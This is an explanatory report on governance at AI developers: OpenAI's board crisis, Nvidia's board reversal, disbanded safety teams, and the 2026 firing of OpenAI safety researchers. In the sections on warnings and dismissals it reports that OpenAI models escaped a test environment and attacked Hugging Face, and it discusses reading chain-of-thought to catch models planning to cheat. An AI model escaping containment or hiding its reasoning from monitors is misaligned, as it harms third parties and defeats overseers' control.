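Toner and McCauley believe they were doing what the board existed to do. According to Daily Journal, Toner testified that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, and she described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Zilis recalled that the board was extremely concerned about not being told. She works for another of Musk's companies, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's. The directors also complained that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. On this view, the directors finally used their power after information had been kept from them, and most of them lost their seats for doing so.

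OpenAI had reasons to treat ChatGPT's launch casually. Its staff thought of it as a modest research preview, and software developers already had access to similar models. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" in testimony. His supporters can point out that the board gave employees almost nothing by which to judge its decision. Shear, the board's own choice as chief executive, said publicly that it hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", that she had wanted Altman to stay, and that she had asked the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board lacked experience.

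Both accounts can be true, since a board can have good grounds for a dismissal and still handle it badly. The sworn testimony strengthens both, because it confirms that two of Altman's most senior colleagues distrusted him and shows how little the directors did to check what those colleagues said.

The testimony weakens a third account, popular in 2023, in which people frightened of AI fought people eager to build it. Fortune (2024) still described Sutskever as worried that Altman was neglecting the risks of AI, but Sutskever's memo was mostly about honesty and management. Safety was part of the dispute, though. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was bad for any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI, and Murati wrote in texts that the directors didn't want Altman's "hand on agi".

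Whether Altman deceived the board remains disputed. When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. His accusers have interests of their own, since Murati and Sutskever both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company, and he still stood by his main criticisms.

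It is easier to judge how the struggle affected the board than whether Altman had been honest. The new board could still dismiss him, but its members knew that he had been reinstated after the last attempt and that most of the directors behind it had lost their seats.

### Why four votes weren't enough

The directors relied on their majority of board votes, but employees and Microsoft, who had no votes, had the power to decide the outcome. In the coalition model's terms, the directors' majority wasn't self-enforcing.

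Employees had a lot of money at stake. Many held equity in the for-profit company, and investors were preparing to buy some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, which made them more independent, but they were also asking the staff to accept a loss they wouldn't share. Employees probably had other motives too. Many admired Altman, and in their letter they complained about how the board had dismissed him.

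Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable because employees could keep working together and, as Microsoft promised, keep their pay. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to look for work separately, and many might have stayed. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the group could have resumed work fairly quickly.

The offer also made staying at OpenAI riskier for employees. Suppose someone preferred to stay if most of her colleagues did. As the list of signatures grew, she had more reason to expect that they would leave and her shares would become worthless, so signing became the safer choice even if she thought the directors were right. Colleagues could also see who had signed, and Toner later said that some staff feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. The number of signatures is therefore good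 evidence that the staff could act together, but weaker evidence of what each of them thought.

Secrecy helped the directors until the vote but harmed them afterwards. If Altman had known about the plan to dismiss him, he could have lobbied Sutskever or tried to add a friendly director, so they had good reason not to warn him. But secrecy also kept them from preparing the staff or Microsoft. Once they had dismissed him, they no longer needed surprise, yet they still didn't explain their decision.

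The directors may have avoided explaining why they fired Altman partly because doing so would have exposed Murati's role. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. Employees saw their chief technology officer backing Altman and didn't know that she had supplied much of the case against him.

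That made her a poor choice as interim chief executive, at least without a firm commitment in advance. According to Toner, Murati didn't want to serve unless the board legitimised its decision, but the board needed her help to legitimise it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". When Murati wouldn't help, the directors had a weekend to find someone else. They chose Shear, who came from outside the company and had no following in it.

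The board had other options. It could have asked Murati to defend the decision publicly before anyone signed the document, and kept Altman in place if she refused. It could have published two or three well-documented examples on the Friday. Or it could have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers checked the memo, which would have given him a hearing and the staff a reason to wait. The risk of leave is that Altman would have had weeks to win over one of the four directors. We can't tell which change would have mattered most, because the equity sale, the Microsoft offer, the silence and the missing successor all affected the same few days.

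### How Nvidia's board reversed itself

The directors of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had some of the advantages that OpenAI's had lacked, but they still reversed their decision, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup recounts that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. In its account, the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but did so on 23 November.

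Before Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, President Donald Trump and Vice-President JD Vance had pressed the directors to do so. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The chairman, Harvey Jones, instead said that Huang's return was in the best interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. The directors voted for it unanimously, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO*, and said that they had heard from senior officials and were confident that his return posed no national security risk.

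Trump has an interest in exaggerating his influence, and shareholders gave the board another reason to change its mind. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and its shares rose by more than 31% on the day he came back. But the directors had ruled out his return when they already knew investors were unhappy, so the lobbying probably mattered. The government also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, which makes a president's request hard for its board to ignore.

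Huang's case wasn't about removing a dissenter, and nobody has reported that Nvidia's staff threatened to leave. The public knew why he had gone, and his temporary replacement, Colette Kress, was the company's established finance chief. A board may therefore need a clear reason and a credible successor to make a dismissal last, but these aren't enough if a powerful outsider wants the old leader back.

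The two boards also had different duties. Nvidia's directors work for shareholders, so a 31% rise in the share price was a reasonable argument for giving in. OpenAI's directors could disregard investors' profits, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and computers to operate.

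## What has happened to safety teams and advisory councils at AI developers?

Safety teams and advisory councils cannot vote out a chief executive, as OpenAI's directors could, and an executive can usually disband them without asking the board. The table lists the best-known cases since 2018. It includes Twitter, then a social-media company, which its owner, Elon Musk, later merged with his AI company, xAI.

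| Developer and date | Body | What it could do | What happened | Stated reason | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2018 | Independent reviewers of its health business | Inspect the business and publish criticism | Closed | The panel suited a British business, not a global one | Unclear |
| Google, April 2019 | Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Advise on AI ethics | Dissolved about a week after Google announced it | It couldn't work as intended | Google promised to seek outside opinions in other ways |
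| Google, 2020–21 | Ethical AI team | Publish research on the harms of AI | Lost both its leaders | Resignation and misconduct, both disputed | The team continued under a new head |
| Twitter, December 2022 | Trust and Safety Council | Advise on abuse and user safety | Dissolved by email | Not the best structure for outside advice | Twitter said it still welcomed members' ideas |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Ethics and society team | Advise product designers on possible harms | Cut from about 30 people to seven, then closed | Reorganisation and company-wide layoffs | Product teams and a central policy office |
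| Meta, November 2023 | Responsible AI team | Look for harms such as bias in models | Split up | Bringing staff closer to products | Mostly the generative AI group |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Superalignment | Research how to control AI smarter than people | Closed after both leaders left | Integrating the work across research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were | Closed when its leader resigned | None beyond the resignation | Other teams |
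| OpenAI, early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission | Closed | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks | Split up, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies | Streamlining | Senior staff for each type of risk |

### Closing an advisory council

Google named eight outsiders to its ethics council in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council before it had met. The pressure came from employees rather than from a leader trying to escape criticism, but Google still lost the outside advice it had said it wanted.

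Twitter's council had existed since 2016 and included about 100 organisations that worked on problems such as harassment and child abuse. In December 2022, three members resigned, saying that users' safety was declining under Musk. Four days later, Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting. The members were volunteers, so Musk needed almost nobody's cooperation to remove them.

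DeepMind's health reviewers had more power, since they could inspect the business and publish what they found. But they covered only one business unit, and their role ended when Google absorbed it. Executives can easily remove an outside check if it depends on a part of the company they can reorganise.

### The departures from Google's ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied the social harms of AI. In 2020 they and several others wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from their training text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

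Gebru says she didn't resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review. Google also objected to an email in which she urged colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity programmes because its leaders weren't accountable.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and searched her own work messages for evidence of it. Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination. Both accounts could be true, because someone can break a security rule while collecting evidence for a genuine complaint.

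The paper appeared in March 2021 despite the departures, and the dispute made it far better known. Google kept the team and put a vice-president, Marian Croak, in charge of its work on responsible AI. But the team's researchers had seen both their leaders go after a dispute that began with the paper.

### Sidelining through the budget

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, so a company can stop their work without firing anyone by withholding it.

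Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI would keep strengthening its safety work and was willing to delay releases, but neither assurance addressed the complaint about computing power.

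It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise set no yearly amounts and the company closed the team after only ten months. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, it owed the team 20 units by July 2027, but it could have supplied five a year or left most of them until the end. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because if OpenAI's total had grown to 300 units, those 20 would have been less than 7% of it.

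Every team at an AI developer wants more computing power, so a shortage alone doesn't show that anyone sidelined the safety researchers. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence because OpenAI had said in advance how much computing power the team would get. To judge whether the team was sidelined, outsiders would need to know how much it requested, how much it received and how often OpenAI refused other teams.

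### Changing who the team answers to

Microsoft shrank its ethics and society team before closing it. In October 2022, the company moved most of the team's roughly 30 members into other groups. In a leaked recording of a meeting about the move, a vice-president said senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, but he declined because the pressure hadn't changed. The seven people who remained had far more work than they could do, and Microsoft closed the team five months later. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules, but lost people who had helped designers apply them.

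In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan, Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving at the same time.

The new structure lets Glaese raise a safety problem while researchers are still designing a model, when it is easier to fix. But she is also responsible for research, so she may have to choose between her two duties before a dispute reaches anyone above her. If she sides with research, the chief executive might never hear the safety objection.

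Frequent changes of leader can weaken a team too. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to work on healthcare. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only safety-focused person at the company with any real power. But Candela described his move as a welcome return to hands-on work, and OpenAI said it had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group.

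OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness in February 2026. After about five months, he moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). None of Preparedness's three heads lasted a year. Even if each had good reasons to move, such short terms leave little time to learn the job and win allies.

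### Warnings that ran into a release date

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

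This account comes from a New York Times report, which DT Next republished in full as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The reporters saw the messages, so the evidence for the warnings isn't only the memory of two anonymous people. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives OpenAI's defenders a reason to question its coverage, but not to dismiss the messages.

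OpenAI's own investigation supports part of the employees' case. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI replayed the incident in October with new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might therefore have stopped the attack, but a replay is an easier test than live use because the engineers already know what went wrong.

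A release date was enough to limit the influence of the two employees, who could only advise, so the executives didn't need to remove them. Suppose a proper test takes six weeks and the launch is in two. The testers can either run a shorter test or ask for a delay. If they ask for a delay, they have to justify it before they have the test results that would support their case. Thiokol's engineers had the same problem the night before the Challenger launch.

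An earlier sign of this pressure came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions weren't very fair. Shorter tests can be just as good if automation has made them faster, so the number of days matters less than whether the testers finished.

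The warnings also did not reach people outside the company. Twenty House Democrats complained in October 2026 that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August. By then the attack was public, and Congress could have used the emails to judge whether OpenAI had been unlucky or had accepted a known risk.

### Departures at Anthropic and xAI

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that he planned to study poetry. Sharma didn't claim that Anthropic had forced him out or deprived his team of resources, so his letter is evidence that he was discontented, but not that he was removed or sidelined.

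Three members of xAI's small safety staff announced their departures around the turn of the year, shortly before its chatbot, Grok, caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real people. They didn't publicly blame the company. Two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, neither of them a safety officer, later left in the same week, after which half the founders had gone. Their farewells were friendly, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

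Four of the ten cases in the table are from OpenAI, but this count is a poor way to compare it with its rivals. OpenAI has announced many separate teams by name, and journalists cover it closely. A developer that never created an independent safety team would look better on this measure than one that created a good team and later merged it.

### Why else would safety leaders leave?

The best argument for integration is that the people building the models may not read a separate team's warnings. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that other teams were continuing some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His testimony supports the company's explanation but doesn't show how much of the work stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that AGI Readiness's economics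 work went to OpenAI's chief economist, while the team's former leader, Miles Brundage, didn't say where the other staff were going.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker example of losing a safety check than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes seven people who promoted the company's mission, whereas *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) describes a team that kept models safe and trustworthy. If Platformer is right, closing the team probably did little to reduce OpenAI's ability to stop a dangerous release.

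Events after the reported break-up of Preparedness also support OpenAI's case. In early August 2026, the company slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. So someone could still hold back a release, although The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision.

Integration doesn't explain why people left the company, but ordinary turnover might. OpenAI was losing leaders in other departments too as it prepared for a stock-market listing. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists departures that year from product development, marketing and sales, among others. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped back because of illness. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source says people saw the departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. If those leaders included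 anyone from safety, OpenAI may have removed them, but for their performance rather than their objections.

Better offers also draw people away, because several AI developers compete for the same few specialists. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, as did Andrea Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. But where someone went doesn't show why they left. A researcher might join a rival for more money, or for the computing power and influence that her old employer refused her.

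Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and then became its "chief futurist", announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. According to 莊 in *OpenAI再失一名元老*, he said there was no special reason and that he had been considering it for a long time. He also thought he could work on AI safety outside a frontier developer. His explanation deserves some weight, especially since he had been willing to argue about safety in front of colleagues. It may still be incomplete, because OpenAI had closed his team only five months earlier, and departing employees often avoid criticizing their employer, sometimes because their contracts discourage it.

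Even less is known about why Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* warns that inferring a shared disagreement from several departures would be unfair without evidence connecting them. For Bakalar's post, whether OpenAI appoints a successor matters more than her reasons for leaving, because a company with one ethicist loses the whole function when that person leaves.

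### What a base rate would need

Reports name at least four senior people with safety or ethics backgrounds who left OpenAI between January and August 2026: Heidecke, Achiam, Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. They also name at least seven senior people who left from other areas. Whether safety staff left at a higher rate than similar people in other jobs depends on how many senior people each group had.

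| Invented number of senior posts | Safety and ethics leavers | Other leavers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in safety and ethics, 70 elsewhere | 4 of 10 (40%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| 20 in safety and ethics, 35 elsewhere | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |

In the first case, safety leaders left four times as often as their colleagues, while in the second they left at the same rate. Nobody appears to have published the real numbers.

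The closest thing to a departure rate is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in Fortune (2024). He thought nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, reducing the group from about 30 to 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo was a critic counting from memory, and he gave no comparable figure for other researchers. The share also depends on who counts as safety staff. Kolter testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, under a broader definition and after two years of growth. Fourteen departures would be 47% of a group of 30 but 7% of a group of 200.

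A sound comparison requires defining safety staff before counting anyone. Researchers would then track everyone who held such a job on a given date, including those who stayed, and compare them with other staff of similar seniority and length of service. They would record transfers separately from resignations and dismissals, because Mądry and Candela lost their safety roles without leaving the company. Repeating the count at several developers would show whether any one of them was unusual.

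Counting closed teams has the same problem. Panda called the end of Mission Alignment the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, a count that omits AGI Readiness. The Next Web later called Preparedness the third, which omits Mission Alignment. An auditor with access to the developers' personnel records could calculate the rates more accurately and publish them without naming anyone.

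## When an AI developer dismisses a critic, how can outsiders tell why?

Departure rates could show whether a developer loses safety staff unusually fast, but not why it dismissed a particular person. Outsiders usually have two conflicting accounts of the reason and very few documents. This was the case when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on about 1 October 2026.

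### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All three worked on keeping AI models under human control. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that Wang co-authored. It was about chain of thought, the notes that many models write while working through a problem. Engineers who read these notes can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. The paper urged developers to preserve this ability, which they would lose if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

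The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his own version before sharing it. He also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

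Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR conduct a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. On 9 September, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) published a letter warning that OpenAI might have limited METR's inquiry.

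Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, campaigned for "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. She and more than 1,300 others signed a petition asking the US government to do this. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security investigators called in several employees, including the three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

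About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. They all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

### What OpenAI told them and what it told the public

The three dismissed researchers describe different reasons for their firing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "Talking to METR was my job," in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

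Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking. Both men say OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages.

OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

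On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also wanted a clear rule on how employees may work with safety organisations.

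OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed models' reasoning needs to stay readable and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. But it stood by the dismissals, saying that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", without linking this to METR, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once.

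OpenAI has not said publicly what the additional breach was. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, according to Constantin. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. As of the start of December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a reply, and there were no reports of a lawsuit by the three or of an official finding about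 their dismissals.

### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher for alleged leaking before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from safety to research on AI reasoning (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive.

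Aschenbrenner blamed his dismissal on a different document, a memo warning OpenAI's board that the company was too weakly protected against spies, especially Chinese ones. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts his claims that he received an official warning for sending the memo to the board, and that investigators later questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever and apparently didn't sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

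Aschenbrenner said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI explicitly told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. If accurate, this is much stronger evidence than timing. But OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and no court has tested either account. Izmailov's dismissal slightly supports OpenAI's account, because he wasn't known for criticising its security. It would be stronger support if both men had leaked similar information, but the company hasn't said what either of them leaked.

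Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, lost her job in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from Demand Progress, which campaigns for such laws. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports.

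An investigator could ignore Beiermeister's views on erotica and still establish whether she had discriminated against her colleague. The alleged breach is harder to separate from the safety work in the cases of Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner, because all three talked to outsiders about safety and OpenAI accused them of saying too much. They might have broken a confidentiality rule because they were trying to make AI safer.

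### How courts infer a motive

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people for almost any reason, or for none. An employee who claims retaliation therefore usually has to rely on a law that forbids it. She has to show that she did something the law protects (such as reporting suspected fraud), that her employer knew, and that what she did influenced the decision to punish her. Raising a concern about a risky AI model isn't always protected.

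Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so courts look for indirect evidence, such as a dismissal soon after a complaint. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that if timing is the only evidence, the two events must be "very close" together, and it cited rulings in which three or four months was too long. It also said that employers may go ahead with a decision they were already considering when the complaint arrived.

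Courts also compare the employee with colleagues who did the same thing but hadn't complained, and check whether the employer's story has changed. If a manager blames budget cuts in March and misconduct in June, jurors may doubt both reasons. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that jurors may infer an illegal motive from a false explanation. They don't have to draw that inference, since employers sometimes lie to hide something embarrassing but legal.

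Laws differ on how much a complaint must have influenced a dismissal. The leading case on the test more generous to whistleblowers is *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports expressed his own views. In the winter of 2011–12, he told his manager that the trading desk was pressing him to slant them. The manager had recently given him a strong performance review, but recommended removing him or transferring him to a job where he wouldn't have to certify reports. UBS dismissed him in February 2012 and said it was cutting jobs.

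A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't required him to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report financial fraud, Murray had to show only that his complaint was a contributing factor in the dismissal, not that UBS acted out of hostility towards him. A manager who likes a whistleblower but dismisses him because his honesty is losing the company money still breaks the law.

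Once an employee has proved that, the employer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. This is a higher standard than the employee's, who only has to show that his claim is more likely than not to be true.

In February 2025, the appeals court threw out the verdict for Murray again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. The majority thought that jurors might therefore have found against UBS even if Murray's complaint hadn't actually contributed to it. The court ordered a new trial, 13 years after Murray lost his job.

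California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, uses the same contributing-factor test in its main whistleblower law, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Since 2024, California courts have also presumed retaliation in many cases where the employer punished the worker within 90 days of the protected complaint, unless the employer rebuts that presumption.

If OpenAI's three researchers sued and a court decided that the law protected their complaints, they could easily prove that the company knew about the complaints, because they had taken them to senior people. The timing also helps them. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Balesni recalls asking colleagues in the week he left why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised. But when people complain constantly, any dismissal will come soon after a complaint, whatever the reason for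 it. The article about Astra also gives OpenAI an independent explanation for starting an inquiry in September.

OpenAI's explanations have become broader, but they don't clearly contradict each other, since they all concern the handling of sensitive information. But the reason it gave Wang is harder to reconcile with its later comment that her access to the executive's email wasn't a problem. OpenAI might have meant that she misused that access, but it hasn't said so.

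### How much does the timing prove?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain company punishes its critics. An employee criticises the company, investigators catch her breaking a confidentiality rule, and it dismisses her. Assume that a company that punishes critics dismisses 80% of the critics it catches breaking this rule, while other companies treat critics and non-critics alike. If q is the share of non-critics who lose their jobs for the same breach, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance that this company punishes critics as

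(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × q)

| Non-critics who lose their jobs for the same breach | Chance that the company punishes critics | Chance that this critic would otherwise have kept her job |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 67% | 58% |
| 2% | 91% | 89% |

The third row works out as follows for 1,000 hypothetical companies that have each caught one critic. The 200 companies that punish critics dismiss 160 of them. The other 800 dismiss 10% of theirs, or 80. So companies that punish critics make 160 of the 240 dismissals, or 67%. But they would have dismissed 20 of those 160 people even if they had never criticised anyone. The remaining 140, or 58% of all those dismissed, lost their jobs because of their criticism, and this share is what matters for the employer's defence in a case like Murray's.

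A dismissal soon after criticism can therefore be strong evidence of retaliation or no evidence at all, depending on how often non-critics lose their jobs for the same breach. Nobody outside OpenAI knows this rate for the company, and the two sides disagree about what the breach was. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If many employees use them with outsiders and keep their jobs, his dismissal looks suspicious. But if one of the three gave an outsider the design of Astra, that person's dismissal would reveal very little about OpenAI's attitude to criticism, because most companies would probably dismiss anyone who did that.

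The company's choice of whom to investigate matters too. Suppose 100 employees have broken the same rule, and ten of them are critics. Investigators check the phones of five critics and five of the others, and the company dismisses all ten. It has treated everyone it caught identically, yet half the critics have lost their jobs, compared with about 6% of the rest. The choice could still be innocent if the critics talked most to the suspected leaker, as may have been true at OpenAI.

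The three dismissals are not independent pieces of evidence, because they all came from one inquiry. If the investigators were wrong about Greenblatt, they may have been wrong about everyone who wrote to him. So the dismissals could also be the result of an honest mistake, rather than misconduct or retaliation. Part of Balesni wishes that it was all a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case the three would be blameless, and OpenAI wouldn't have been trying to silence them.

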